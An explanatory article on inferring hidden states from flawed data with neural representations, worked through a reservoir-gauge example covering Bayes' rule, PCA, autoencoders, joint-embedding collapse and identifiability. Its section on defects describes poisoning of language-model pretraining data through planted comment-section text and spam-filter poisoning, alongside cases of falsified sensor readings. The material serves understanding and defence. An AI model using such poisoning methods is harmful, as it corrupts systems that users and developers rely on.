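# Inferring the state of the world from unreliable data with learned representations

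## The hidden state and the unreliable data

Hidden-state inference means using data to work out facts that affect the data but that nobody can observe directly. A doctor does it when she infers an infection from a temperature and a blood count, and a weather service does it when it estimates the state of the atmosphere from station and satellite readings. The data always contain errors. Some come from measurement, some from counting the same report several times, and some from people who want the estimate to be wrong. Neural networks now do much of this inference by compressing images, instrument readings or text into a few numbers. Engineers hope that these numbers follow the facts, but this is hard to check because nobody can observe the facts directly.

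The operator of a reservoir needs to know its water level but works in a control room some miles away. Five gauges report the level, and the operator sees only their readings.

### State, observation and nuisance

The *state*, written s, is the set of facts about the world that one wants to know and cannot observe directly. Here it is the water level. An *observation*, written x, is a reading, image, record or text that depends on the state and on other things as well. Variation in x that carries no information about the state of interest is *nuisance*, written n. One equation ties them together:

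x = g(s, n)

The function g represents every step from the water to the number on the screen: the pressure on the sensor, the cable, the conversion into metres and the rounding. For a gauge, n includes waves and a sagging mount. For a camera pointed at the dam wall, it includes fog and dirt on the lens.

What counts as nuisance depends on the question. Ripples are nuisance to someone measuring the water level, but part of the state to someone studying wind over water. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, similarly writes that a model need only reproduce the properties of reality that matter for its purpose. Zhu describes the link between state and observation with a probability distribution, p(x | s), which gives the probability of each possible reading x when the state is s. This is equivalent to the equation above if n determines which of the possible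 readings occurs. In Zhu's account, the state also changes over time, and the next state depends on the current one and on what the operator does, such as starting a pump. An encoder (defined below) together with a learned rule for these changes is a *world model*.

Inverting g means inferring the level from the reading. Suppose a pressure gauge calculates the level from the weight of water above it and its own surveyed height. If the gauge has moved n metres up its mounting without anyone noticing, it has n metres less water above it, so g(s, n) = s − n. A reading of 40 metres is then equally consistent with a level of 40 metres and the gauge in place, or a level of 41 metres and the gauge one metre too high. One equation with two unknowns has no unique solution, so inversion can give at most a set of candidate levels with some notion of how probable each is.

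The learner also does not know the measurement process g. In *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) treat the observation as the output of an unknown measurement process applied to hidden variables, and the learner has only that output. *Identifiability* is the question of whether the data and the stated assumptions determine the hidden variables, up to some named ambiguity such as rotation.

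### Training, loss, encoder and decoder

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called *parameters*. An *encoder* is a network that maps an observation to a short list of numbers, called the *representation* and written z. A *decoder* maps z back to an observation. The *loss* is a number that measures how far the network's output is from a target, and *training* is the process of lowering it. A program runs an example through the network, computes the loss, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats this over many examples.

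In the general scheme that Li and colleagues set out, the designer chooses a target and may add a penalty on the shape of z. The target can be a label that someone supplies, such as a level measured by hand. It can also be the observation itself. In that case, with f for the encoder and d for the decoder, the loss is the squared error

‖x − d(f(x))‖²

and z has to carry enough information to rebuild x.

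Suppose the five gauges read 40.1, 39.9, 40.0, 40.2 and 39.8 metres. Suppose also that the encoder may output only one number, z, and the decoder predicts that every gauge reads z. The squared errors add up to 0.10 when z = 40.0 and 5.10 when z = 41.0, so training pushes the encoder towards 40.0, which looks like the right answer.

A representation with a low loss may still be wrong about the state. If all five gauges sit one metre too high, the true level is 41.0, but the readings are the same five numbers and the loss at z = 40.0 is still 0.10, because the formula doesn't include the true level. A low loss shows that the representation agrees with the data. To conclude that it also matches the state, we need some further reason to believe the data.

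Once the loss stops falling, engineers usually freeze the parameters and run the encoder on new readings. This second stage is called *use*. The distinction between training and use matters because an attacker can interfere during either stage.

### Four defects

| Defect | Stage it strikes | What goes wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Messy data | Measurement | Noise, gaps or bias enter x by accident |
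| Redundant data | Combination | Many sources cover one fact, and someone may count them as more evidence than they are |
| Poisoned data | Training | Someone alters or plants examples, so the encoder learns the wrong mapping |
| Falsified readings | Use | Someone alters x; the encoder is sound and its input is false |

Averaging many readings reduces noise, which scatters them around the true value, but not bias, which shifts them all in the same direction. Biased readings contributed to a dam failure at Taum Sauk, a pumped-storage plant in Missouri where the utility AmerenUE pumped water up to a hilltop reservoir and let it run back down through turbines. On the morning of 14 December 2005, the pumps overfilled the upper reservoir and its dam gave way. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) sent a team to investigate. According to FERC's *Report of Findings on the Overtopping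 and Embankment Breach* (2006), the pipes that housed the level instruments had come loose from the dam, and the instruments showed levels lower than the true ones. The readings came from two pressure sensors; the plant had stopped using a third because it was inaccurate.

AmerenUE meant to stop filling just one foot below the lowest part of the wall, and FERC found signs that the water may have routinely come within a quarter of a foot of it. Staff discovered the loose pipes in early October and reprogrammed the pumps to stop at an indicated level two feet lower than before. A fixed correction helps only while the bias stays the same size, and a loose pipe can move again. Ten weeks later the reservoir overflowed and emptied within 25 minutes.

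**Redundant data.** Having several sources on one fact usually helps, and designers often add them deliberately. Taum Sauk's upper reservoir had no spillway to carry off excess water. According to RIZZO, the engineering firm that investigated the breach for the owner, the design relied on redundant water-level instruments to keep the pumps from overfilling it. These included pressure sensors and two probes near the rim that would signal a shutdown when they got wet. FERC found two faults in the probe backup. The probes sat higher than the lowest point of the wall, so water would already be spilling over by the time it reached them. A change to the control program also required both probes to be wet before the pumps would stop, when one should have been enough. If each probe works 95% of the time and they fail independently, a rule that acts on either one works 99.75% of the time, while a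 rule that waits for both works about 90% of the time, which is worse than using a single probe.

A hundred web pages that copy one press release look like a hundred sources, but together they provide only as much evidence as a single source.

**Poisoned data.** Gmail's spam filter learns partly from users who mark messages as spam or not spam. Drawing on Google's anti-abuse work, *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) reported that spammers had tried to shift the boundary the filter learned by marking large amounts of spam as "not spam". It counted at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018, but did not report how far any of them moved the boundary.

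Language models learn from sources that are far more open. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much text planted in public comment sections could get into training data. They simulated the planting and put nothing on live websites. Of about 182,000 crawled pages, 3.4% had comments. About 72% of the planted comments survived the step that extracts plain text, and 5.5% of the pages concerned then passed the quality filters. Multiplying these rates gives about 0.13% of documents, which is about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, the training collection the team used for comparison. When the team trained small models on controlled traces of planted text, the models shifted towards the planted preferences. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* covers anti-AI activists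 who want to do this to commercial models, though the aim alone doesn't show that they can.

**Falsified readings.** A model may be perfectly good and still receive false readings. Filling stations in the United States measure the fuel in their underground tanks with automatic gauges, many of which were reachable over the internet. In *Hackers have breached tank readers at US gas stations*, Lyngaas reported for CNN in May 2026 that intruders had in some cases changed the displayed readings (x) while the actual fuel levels (s) stayed the same. His sources suspected Iran and knew of no physical damage. In June, NSA (2026) confirmed that intruders had compromised and modified such gauges, but did not attribute the activity to anyone. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and its partners warn in the joint fact sheet that an intruder with this access could alter tank volumes and also disable alerts.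 Disabling alerts is worse because it in effect removes the observation that might have contradicted the altered volumes.

A suspected case from Paris is different. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim) reported that France's weather agency had filed a complaint over tampering with the equipment that measures the city's daily temperature at Charles de Gaulle airport. Twice in April 2026, users of a betting site had won money on unexpected temperature spikes. Local meteorologists ruled out a natural cause, according to NPR (2026), which also published a comparison of the spike with readings from another Paris sensor. Investigators have not said what happened. If someone warmed the air around the sensor, as weather watchers online suspect, then the sensor worked correctly and the culprit acted on n.

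The last two defects need different repairs. After a falsified reading, the operator restores the gauge and the next estimate is good. After poisoning, the encoder has learned the wrong thing, so its estimates stay wrong even with accurate readings until someone retrains it. Falsified readings can also cause poisoning, since live readings are often used later as training data.

### Bayes' rule and the five gauges

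In a simpler version of the reservoir example, the level is either "high" or "normal", and each gauge reports one of those words. Each gauge is right 80% of the time in either state, and their errors are independent. Before anyone looks at the gauges, the two states are equally probable. Four gauges then read "high" and one reads "normal".

Bayes' rule gives the probability of each state once the observations are in:

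P(s | x) = P(x | s) × P(s) / P(x)

P(s) is the *prior*, the probability of state s before the readings. P(x | s) is the probability of the readings x if the state is s. P(x) is the overall probability of the readings, and dividing by it makes the probabilities of all the states add up to one. The result, P(s | x), is the *posterior*.

Odds are easier to work with when there are only two states, because P(x) cancels. A gauge reads "high" with probability 0.8 if the level is high and 0.2 if it is normal, so each "high" reading multiplies the odds of a high level by 4, and each "normal" reading divides them by 4. If the odds start even, four "high" readings and one "normal" reading bring them to 4³, or 64 to 1. The probability of a high level is then 64/65, about 98.5%.

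The figure is only as accurate as its inputs, one of which is the even prior. If the level is high on one day in a hundred, the starting odds of a high level are 1 to 99, and the same five readings raise them to 64 to 99. The probability of a high level is then 39%, so a normal level is more likely even though four of the five gauges read high.

The calculation also assumes the gauges' accuracies are known. If each gauge is right 60% of the time, each reading changes the odds by a factor of 1.5 and the posterior is 77%. An operator rarely knows the accuracy exactly and has to estimate it from past readings, which is difficult without an independent record of the true level.

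Multiplying the factors assumes that the gauges' errors are independent. A *shared error*, which several gauges make because of a common cause, breaks that assumption. The factor of 4 also assumes that wrong readings come from ordinary faults. If an intruder controls a gauge, its reading depends on what the intruder wants the operator to believe, so the 80% record from normal operation no longer applies.

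The easiest assumption to overlook is that the list of states is complete. Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the listed states even if the true one is missing, so a high posterior doesn't show that the list is complete. Suppose the level could also be so low that the gauges hang dry, and that a dry gauge wrongly reads "high" nine times in ten. With equal priors on the three states, the same readings reduce the probability of "high" from 98.5% to 55% and give "very low" 44%.

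Reporting only that the level is "high", without a probability, discards most of the evidence. The report would be the same whether the gauges split three to two, four to one or five to none in favor of "high", although the probabilities are 80%, 98.5% and 99.9%. The posterior also serves as the prior for the next reading. If four of five gauges read "high" and a sixth does too, the odds rise from 64:1 to 256:1 without anyone redoing the earlier steps.

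The other reason is that some mistakes do more harm than others. Suppose instead that four gauges read "normal" and one reads "high". With the original even prior, the probability of a high level is about 1.5%. If stopping the pumps unnecessarily does 1 unit of harm and pumping into a full reservoir does 100, the expected harm is about 1.5 units for continuing and just under 1 for stopping. The operator should therefore stop, even though the level is very probably normal. The operator couldn't make this comparison if the only information reported were "normal".

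## How a network learns a compact description of its data

The Bayes calculation began with a list of two or three possible states. A network given a year of gauge logs or camera images has no such list and must find a short description of those millions of numbers itself. This can work because most data vary in far fewer ways than their size suggests.

### Many numbers, few directions

Each set of readings from the five gauges is a point in a space with one axis per gauge. If the gauges were perfect, the readings would rise and fall together and the points would lie on a straight line. Noise scatters the points around the line, but position along it still describes nearly all the variation. A camera pointed at the dam wall produces perhaps a million pixel values, yet most changes in the image come from the water level, the sun, the weather and small movements of the camera.

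The *manifold hypothesis* generalizes this. It holds that data with N numbers per record lie on or near a smooth, possibly curved surface (a *manifold*) where k coordinates specify a position, with k much smaller than N. The number k is the *intrinsic dimension*.

One way to estimate k is to count neighbors. On a line, doubling the radius around a point doubles the number of data points within it. On a sheet the number quadruples, and in k dimensions it grows by a factor of 2ᵏ. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, applied an estimator based on this idea to ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Each photograph has 150,528 numbers, but the estimates of k were between 26 and 43, depending on how many neighbors the estimator used. Nobody knows the true k for photographs, so the team also tested the estimator on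 artificial images from a generator with only 10 free inputs, and the estimates settled around 10. They found that classifiers need more training examples as k rises, while enlarging the images makes almost no difference to the number needed.

*Dimension-independent rates for structured neural density estimation* (2024) cites a 2008 finding by Carlsson and colleagues that patches of 3 × 3 pixels from natural images also concentrate around a two-dimensional surface. The hypothesis that data lie near a lower-dimensional surface fails when the variables are independent. For example, describing the readings of a hundred gauges on a hundred unconnected reservoirs takes a hundred numbers.

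The exact value of k is much less certain than the claim that it is small. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, 2025) tested eight estimators and found that their performance varies with the size of the neighborhood they examine, the curvature of the surface, the noise and the number of records. There may also be no single k. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (Brown, Caterini and Ross, 2022) found that several separate surfaces of different dimensions describe common image collections better than one surface does.

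The few directions also may not be the interesting ones. For example, the changing angle of the sun is one of the main sources of variation in pictures of the dam, but it is a nuisance to the operator.

### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) takes records of N numbers, subtracts the average record, and finds the k perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. For each record, it outputs z, the record's position along those directions. Equivalently, PCA finds the k-dimensional subspace that minimizes the total squared distance between the centered records and their projections onto it.

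Suppose the level varies with a standard deviation of 1 metre and each gauge adds an independent error of 0.1 metres. The variance is 5 × 1 + 0.01 = 5.01 along the direction in which all five gauges rise together, and 0.01 along each of the other four directions. The first direction therefore accounts for 5.01/5.05, or 99.2%, of the total variance, and PCA with k = 1 keeps only this direction.

Dropping directions also removes noise. If 100 sensors have independent errors, each with variance 1, the expected sum of the squared errors is 100. This noise is spread equally, on average, across 100 perpendicular directions, so projecting onto a 5-dimensional subspace reduces the expected sum to 5. If the true signal lies entirely in that subspace, the projection doesn't change it, and the typical size of the error falls to √0.05, or about 22%, of what it was.

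The calculation depends on the subspace being correct and the noise being spread equally. Projection does not remove errors that lie inside the subspace. For example, if all the sensors drift upward in the same pattern as a real rise in the water, all of the drift remains.

PCA usually goes wrong because it ranks directions by variance, which may not match their importance. If a thermometer is added to the five gauges and its readings have a standard deviation of 8 °C over the year, its variance is 64, against 5.01 for the water. The one direction that PCA keeps with k = 1 then mostly tracks temperature. Engineers usually rescale the columns first, but they have to choose the scales themselves, based on what they think matters. A single wildly wrong reading, such as an error code logged as 9,999 metres, can also pull the first direction towards itself. A variant called robust PCA is designed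 to withstand this.

PCA is also limited to flat subspaces. Averaging two pictures of the dam, with the water at 40 and 41 metres, gives a double exposure with two faint waterlines. A picture of the water at 40.5 metres has only one waterline, so the pictures must lie along a curve.

### Autoencoders, plain and variational

An *autoencoder* is the encoder and decoder described earlier, trained to rebuild x from a much shorter z. If both networks compute only weighted sums, the best they can do is find the same subspace as PCA. With nonlinear networks, z can follow the curve, and a decoder that receives z = 40.5 can draw one sharp waterline.

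If z is too long, the network can copy the noise along with everything else. A short z can leave out small but important objects, because the loss adds up the errors over all pixels with equal weight. Suppose a painted depth scale covers 400 pixels of the image and moving clouds cover 300,000. For the same error per pixel, leaving out the clouds adds 750 times as much to the loss as leaving out the scale, so a network with a short z will describe the clouds rather than the scale. Sobal and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*, call this problem object-vanishing and attribute it to the objective, which does not distinguish important objects from the rest.

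The *variational autoencoder*, which Kingma and Welling introduced in 2013, has an encoder that outputs a range of plausible codes instead of a single one: a mean m and a standard deviation v for each coordinate of z. A program draws z at random from that range and the decoder rebuilds x from it. In the notation of Li and colleagues, the loss has two terms:

−log p(x | z) + β · KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

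The first term is a reconstruction error. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, weighted by β. It measures how far the encoder's distribution of codes, q(z | x), is from a fixed reference distribution, p(z), which is usually a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For one coordinate, if the encoder's distribution is a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation v, its divergence from this reference is ½(m² + v² − 1 − ln v²).

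This second term penalizes information in the code. A coordinate with m = 0 and v = 1 for every record adds nothing to the term, and its code is pure noise. A record with m = 1 and v = 0.1 adds about 2.3 units. Training keeps a coordinate only if it lowers the reconstruction error by more than it adds to this term on average, so a small detail such as the depth scale may lose its coordinate. In the extreme case, *posterior collapse*, every coordinate returns to the reference and the decoder ignores z.

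The penalty also makes nearby codes produce similar records, and it lets one generate new records by drawing z from the reference distribution. The distribution q(z | x) is an approximate posterior over the network's own codes, so it gives probabilities for the water level only if z happens to correspond to the water level.

### Denoising and masking

A *denoising autoencoder* receives a damaged record and has to return the original. Let y = x + ε, where ε is random noise that the engineer adds, with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution and variance σ². The loss is ‖x − D(y)‖², with D for the whole network. Many different originals could have produced the same y, and the answer with the lowest average squared error is their mean, E[x | y]. Tweedie's formula gives that mean:

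E[x | y] = y + σ² ∇ log p(y)

Here p(y) is the density of the noisy records, and ∇ log p(y) points in the direction in which that density rises fastest. The best denoiser therefore shifts a noisy record towards places where such records are more common.

The proof is short. The density p(y) is a sum of bell curves, one centered on each possible original x. At the point y, the slope of such a curve is its height times (x − y)/σ², so it points towards x. Adding the slopes over all originals gives

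∇p(y) = p(y) × (E[x | y] − y) / σ²

and dividing by p(y) and rearranging gives the formula.

Suppose one gauge's readings follow a normal distribution with mean 40.0 metres and variance 0.04, and the engineer adds noise with variance 0.01. The noisy readings then have variance 0.05, and ∇ log p(y) equals −(y − 40)/0.05. For a noisy reading of 40.5, this gradient is −10. The formula multiplies it by the noise variance, 0.01, and adds the result to the reading, so the denoiser returns 40.4.

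The same rule changes a reading of 41.0 to 40.8. This is right on average for readings like those in training, but it pulls rare events, such as an overfull reservoir, towards ordinary ones. The formula also accounts only for the noise that the engineer added. Any errors already in the readings are part of x, so the denoiser learns to restore them.

*Masked training* hides part of the record and trains the network to fill it in from the rest. Language models such as BERT learned this way from sentences with missing words, and masked autoencoders learn from images with missing patches. The loss measures only the error on the hidden part. For the reservoir, the network could predict the fifth gauge from the other four. If each gauge has an independent error of 10 cm, the average of the other four predicts the fifth with a typical error of about 11 cm, which is mostly the fifth gauge's own noise.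 No network can predict that noise, so training leads z to keep only what the gauges have in common.

A network trained to predict masked gauge readings from the visible ones learns what the readings have in common, which is usually the water level but can also be a shared error. If all five gauges hang from one sinking pier, each still predicts the others well, so the network learns the sinking along with the water level. The network misses a detail visible in only one place, even if the detail is real, because masking it leaves nothing to predict it from.

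### Predicting the representation itself

Predicting pixels spends effort on ripples and leaves that nobody needs. *Joint-embedding predictive architectures* (JEPAs) avoid this by predicting the representation of the missing or future data instead. For data that arrive in time, the loss is

‖h(f(xₜ)) − f(xₜ₊₁)‖²

where f is the encoder and h is a second network, the predictor. The encoder is free to leave out whatever is hard to predict, since it produces the target as well as the input.

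That freedom lets the encoder output the number 7 for every image and the predictor always predict 7, which makes the loss zero but leaves no information in z. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) gives this construction with an arbitrary constant. Reconstruction doesn't have this problem, because its target is the observation, which the encoder cannot change. Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, call the constant solution complete collapse and distinguish it from dimensional collapse, in which z varies but only within a few of its dimensions.

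Engineers have several ways to prevent collapse:

- **A slow teacher.** A second copy of the encoder computes the targets. Training doesn't adjust this copy directly; its parameters follow a moving average of the main encoder's. *MJEPA* (2026) uses this method for sound and video. A constant still has zero loss, but the encoder no longer lowers the loss by moving the target towards its own prediction.
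- **Negative examples.** The loss requires the prediction to be closer to its own target than to the representations of other records. With nine others, a constant encoder scores all ten the same, and its loss is ln 10, about 2.3, where a good encoder's is close to zero.
- **Penalties on the spread of z.** A method called VICReg penalizes any coordinate whose standard deviation across records falls below a floor, and penalizes pairs of coordinates that vary together.

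LeJEPA uses a penalty of the last kind, called SIGReg. SIGReg projects a batch of representations onto many random directions and measures how far the spread along each one is from a standard bell curve. Balestriero and LeCun prove that representations with this spread in every direction are the best choice when the later task is unknown. This proof is separate from the claim that their method recovers the true hidden variables. They froze one encoder trained this way, and a linear classifier trained on z reached 79% accuracy on ImageNet.

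*LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (Das and Chaudhari, 2026) reports that SIGReg is weaker in practice than in theory. Das and Chaudhari built batches of 256 representations with 64 coordinates that varied in only 48 directions, and adjusted them to make the penalty small. The test behind SIGReg accepted every such batch as a full 64-dimensional cloud. It also accepted 90% of batches that varied in only 32 directions. Increasing the batch size to 1,024 was enough to detect the 48-direction case, but adding more random projections did not help. One repeated image in a batch of 256 raises the penalty by only 0.8%. These batches were artificial, but Das and Chaudhari also measured encoders trained with LeJEPA and found that they used far fewer effective dimensions than they had.

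A representation can have enough spread and still describe the wrong thing. Suppose z is a single number, and technicians remount the second gauge every week with a slightly different offset while the first gauge stays in place. An encoder that outputs the second reading minus the first gets the week's offset. This output passes the test on spread because the offset varies from week to week, and its prediction error within a week is zero, apart from noise, because the offset stays constant during that time. An encoder that outputs the water level has a positive error because inflow and pumping are partly unpredictable. Training therefore produces an encoder that outputs the offset instead of the water level.

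Sobal and colleagues proved a similar result for VICReg and tested it on 17-frame videos of one dot moving over a noisy background. Joint-embedding models located the dot at least as well as reconstruction did when the background changed with every frame. But when the background stayed the same throughout each video, a linear probe (a small model trained to read the dot's position from the frozen representation) could not locate the dot, even after the joint-embedding models had trained on a million sequences. Reconstruction still worked in this case at all but the strongest noise.

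Gulati and Nemenman (2026), in *Contrast encodes inductive bias*, reproduced this failure on real videos of a pendulum with added noise. Without noise, a two-number representation formed a ring that followed the pendulum's angle. When each video had its own fixed noise pattern, the ring broke into separate clusters for different videos. Using more videos or longer ones didn't help, but drawing the negative examples from the same video did, because a noise pattern shared by all its frames can't be used to tell them apart. In the reservoir example, this means comparing Tuesday's readings with Friday's from the same week, which works only if the level covers enough of its range during the week.

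Joint-embedding models can keep unpredictable features as well as slow ones. In *Predictive Closure*, Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026) argue that the encoder selects features as a set. They prove that, when z has a fixed capacity, the ideal encoder keeps the set whose present values give the most information about that set's own next values. The encoder may therefore keep a traffic light that changes at random, because the light helps predict whether a waiting cyclist will move. In their experiments with small image collages and a three-number z, probes found the unpredictable light more accurately as it became more useful for predicting the other images.

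Levy and colleagues point out that, by the same rule, adding sensors for an unrelated but very regular process can displace features that the encoder used to keep. To test this, they made one pair of images more predictable, and the encoder lost information about a second pair that they had not changed. The experiments establish the direction of these effects but not their size in large models trained on natural video.

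### Carrying a representation through time

A single observation is often not enough to predict the next one. If a gauge reads 39.8, 39.9 and then 40.0 metres, the next reading will probably be 40.1, but if it reads 40.2, 40.1 and then 40.0, the next will probably be 39.9. Since the latest reading is the same in both cases, a useful z has to include the rate of change, which an encoder can get only from a series of readings.

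Quellec (2026), in *Constrained latent state modeling*, states the goal as *predictive sufficiency*, which means that once zₜ is known, the earlier observations do not improve a forecast of the later ones.

p(future observations | zₜ) = p(future observations | all observations up to t)

Storing the whole history would satisfy this requirement, so Quellec adds *minimality*, which means keeping as little else as possible. The two requirements conflict in practice because a detail that looks useless now may matter for a later forecast.

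A *recurrent* network approximates this by updating a running memory instead of reprocessing the whole record. At each step, Dreamer, a world model that Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2019, combines its previous memory, its previous z and the last action into a new memory. It predicts the next z from this memory alone. When the new image arrives, the encoder computes z again from both the memory and the image. Training reduces the error in reconstructing the image and predicting the reward, plus a KL term that measures the gap between the predicted z and the one computed with the image.

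Once the model is good enough, the program can skip the image and run forward using only the memory and the predicted z. Dreamer trains its policy, the rule that chooses actions, on these imagined sequences. An operator could use such a model to compare running the pumps for two hours or three. These forecasts typically fail by drifting. If the learned rate of filling is wrong by half a centimetre per hour, a forecast two days ahead is off by 24 cm, and only a new reading can correct it.

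Newer world models often replace the image decoder with joint-embedding prediction, and they inherit its problems. Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AVL-JEPA* that the usual penalties can keep z varied while the model loses information about what each action does. The penalties measure the spread of z across a batch, and varied images give a varied z whether or not z contains information about actions.

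Their remedy adds a small network that infers which action the robot took from the change in z. They then train the model to make the same prediction from clean and slightly noisy images. Under strong image noise on PushT, a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into place, the original model succeeded 15.3% of the time and the modified one 81.5%. The remedy preserves information about what the robot can influence. For a reservoir, that would include the effect of the pumps but not necessarily a slow leak.

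### What compression keeps

All these methods keep whatever lowers their loss, whether or not it is true. Methods that learn by reconstructing their data favor frequent patterns. Suppose an autoencoder learns from 1,000 nightly images of a control panel. On 300 nights an intruder has put the same false "normal" message on the screen, and on 2 nights the panel shows a real overflow alarm. If leaving out either pattern adds a squared error of 1 to each image that contains it, leaving out the false message adds 300 to the total error, while leaving out the alarm adds only 2. A network with room for only one of them therefore keeps the false message. Methods that learn by prediction favor regular patterns, and a false message that appears at the same hour every night is very easy to predict.

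A constant bias is harder to remove because there is no separate pattern to find. If a gauge always reads 20 cm high, its reading is x = s + 0.2, where s is the true level in metres. An encoder can copy the reading (z = x) and the decoder can return z, which gives zero reconstruction loss. The loss is also zero if the encoder subtracts the error (z = x − 0.2) and the decoder adds it back, or if they subtract and add 7 metres instead. Only the encoder that subtracts 0.2 recovers the true level, but all three fit the data equally well.

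Prediction over time doesn't reveal a constant bias. If a gauge always reads 0.2 metres too high, a rise from 40.0 to 40.1 metres appears as a rise from 40.2 to 40.3, so a model of the changes is exactly as accurate with the bias as without it. Unlike the weekly offset on the remounted gauge, which varied across the data and could take over a coordinate of z, a constant bias takes up no coordinate of its own. The coordinate that describes the water simply represents the true level plus 0.2 metres.

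The denoiser from the earlier calculation also leaves the bias in place. The bias shifts the center of its training readings from 40.0 to 40.2 metres. Given a noisy reading of 40.7, the denoiser moves it 10 cm towards the center and returns 40.6. That is the best estimate of what the gauge would have read without the added noise, but the corresponding estimate of the water level is 40.4. More readings from the same gauge would not remove the error, but one tape measurement from the rim of the dam would reveal it.

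## When the learned description matches the true state

In the biased gauge example, an encoder can fit its data perfectly and still be 20 cm off. This error is mild because the learned number still rises and falls with the water. With two or more hidden variables, an encoder can also fit perfectly without any single learned number following the water level.

### Different variables, identical data

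Suppose the state has two parts, the water level s₁ and the water temperature s₂. Both are in standard deviations from their averages, follow a standard bell curve and are independent. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees:

z₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and z₂ = (s₂ − s₁)/√2

Each new variable has mean 0 and variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, and jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent. The pair (z₁, z₂) therefore has the same distribution as (s₁, s₂). The distribution stays the same because the joint density depends only on the distance from the center, which a rotation doesn't change.

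A decoder can undo the rotation before it produces the readings, so both descriptions generate identical data, and collecting more data can't distinguish them. The difference still matters to the operator. The value of z₁ is 1.41 whether the level is two standard deviations high and the temperature is average or the other way around, so an alarm on z₁ would go off for a warm reservoir as readily as for a full one.

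The problem also arises with variables that don't follow a bell curve. *Independent component analysis* (ICA) tries to recover independent hidden variables from mixtures of them. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that independence alone is not enough to identify these variables when the mixture is nonlinear. Their construction works on any two continuous measurements, x₁ and x₂. Let u₁ be the percentile of today's x₁ among all days, and let u₂ be the percentile of today's x₂ among only the days with the same x₁. Since u₂ is spread evenly from 0 to 100 whatever x₁ is, u₁ and u₂ are independent. Starting with x₂ instead generally gives a different independent pair, and neither pair has to match the hidden variables.

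Locatello and colleagues proved a related result in 2019 for *unsupervised disentanglement*, which tries to make each coordinate of z follow one hidden factor without using labels. Any two or more independent continuous variables can all be mixed together in infinitely many ways without changing their joint distribution. For example, we can convert each variable to a standard bell curve by matching percentiles, rotate the results, and convert back. The unmixed variables therefore can't be identified from the distribution of the data alone, and any preference for them has to come from the designer's assumptions.

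*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) describes a mixture that is worse than a rotation. It is a spiral, which turns each point around the center by an angle proportional to its distance. In the paper's version, a point one standard deviation out turns by 180 degrees and a point two standard deviations out turns by 360. Each ring of points turns as a whole, so the cloud keeps exactly the same bell-curve distribution. When the temperature is average, a water level of +1 standard deviation becomes −1, but a level of +2 stays at +2. The output has exactly the distribution that minimizes LeJEPA's SIGReg penalty, yet its first coordinate doesn't consistently rise with the water level.

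### Degrees of recovery

Some ambiguity nearly always remains, so identifiability theorems guarantee recovery up to a specified ambiguity. Let s be the list of N true variables and z the list of N learned coordinates.

Recovery *up to rotation* means that the learned description z equals Qs, where s is the true state and the matrix Q rotates or reflects the space without stretching it, so distances between states stay the same. Klindt and colleagues prove that planning in z gives the same best actions as planning in s if the costs depend only on quantities that Q preserves, such as the distance to a goal.

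Recovery *up to an affine map* means that the learned description z equals As + b, where s is the true state, A is an invertible matrix and b is a constant offset. Distances may change, but the level still equals a weighted sum of z's coordinates plus a constant. By this standard, the encoder that copied a gauge that reads 20 cm too high succeeded completely. To convert z into a level in metres, the operator must estimate N weights and one offset, which takes at least N + 1 independent measurements of the level.

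In *variable by variable* recovery, each coordinate of z is one true variable, possibly with its sign reversed, and the order of the variables is unknown. An alarm on a single coordinate requires this kind of recovery.

### What restores identifiability

Most remedies use information beyond the distribution of single observations. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) surveys many of them, and the two-variable reservoir shows how they work.

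Changes over time can reveal the rotation. Suppose the level has a correlation of 0.99 from one day to the next and the temperature has a correlation of 0.90. Today's level gives no information about tomorrow's temperature, but the covariance between today's z₂ and tomorrow's z₁ is (0.90 − 0.99)/2 = −0.045, so the mixing is detectable. If the level and temperature changed at the same rate, this covariance would be zero and the rotation would again be undetectable.

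Changing conditions help in a similar way. If the temperature's variance rises from 1 in spring to 4 in summer while the level's stays at 1, the covariance of z₁ and z₂ rises from 0 to 1.5. Only the unmixed variables are uncorrelated in both seasons.

With several views, such as a camera and a pressure gauge, the encoder can extract the information they share. This excludes disturbances that affect only one of them, such as fog for the camera or a loose mount for the gauge. Intervention is more direct. If an operator opens a valve and the level falls, the coordinates that change are the ones that contain the level, provided the valve doesn't also change the temperature. The last remedy, sparsity, assumes that each hidden variable affects only some of the observations. DSReg, discussed below, relies on this assumption.

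### LeJEPA in a Gaussian world

Klindt and colleagues use time to rule out every mixture except a rotation. They assume that the hidden variables are independent of one another, that their distribution doesn't change over time, and that each variable's next value is a function of its present value plus independent noise. For their main theorem they also assume that the variables are Gaussian and follow

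s′ = ρs + √(1 − ρ²) η

where s′ is the next state, η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between successive states. The variance stays at ρ² + (1 − ρ²) = 1. The observation is x = g(s), with an unknown and possibly very nonlinear g but no nuisance.

In this version of joint-embedding training, which has no predictor, the encoder minimizes the average of ‖z′ − z‖², the squared distance between successive representations, under the condition that z follows a standard normal distribution in every direction. This condition fixes the variance of each coordinate at 1, so a coordinate's loss is 2 minus twice the correlation between its successive values. Minimizing the loss therefore means maximizing these correlations.

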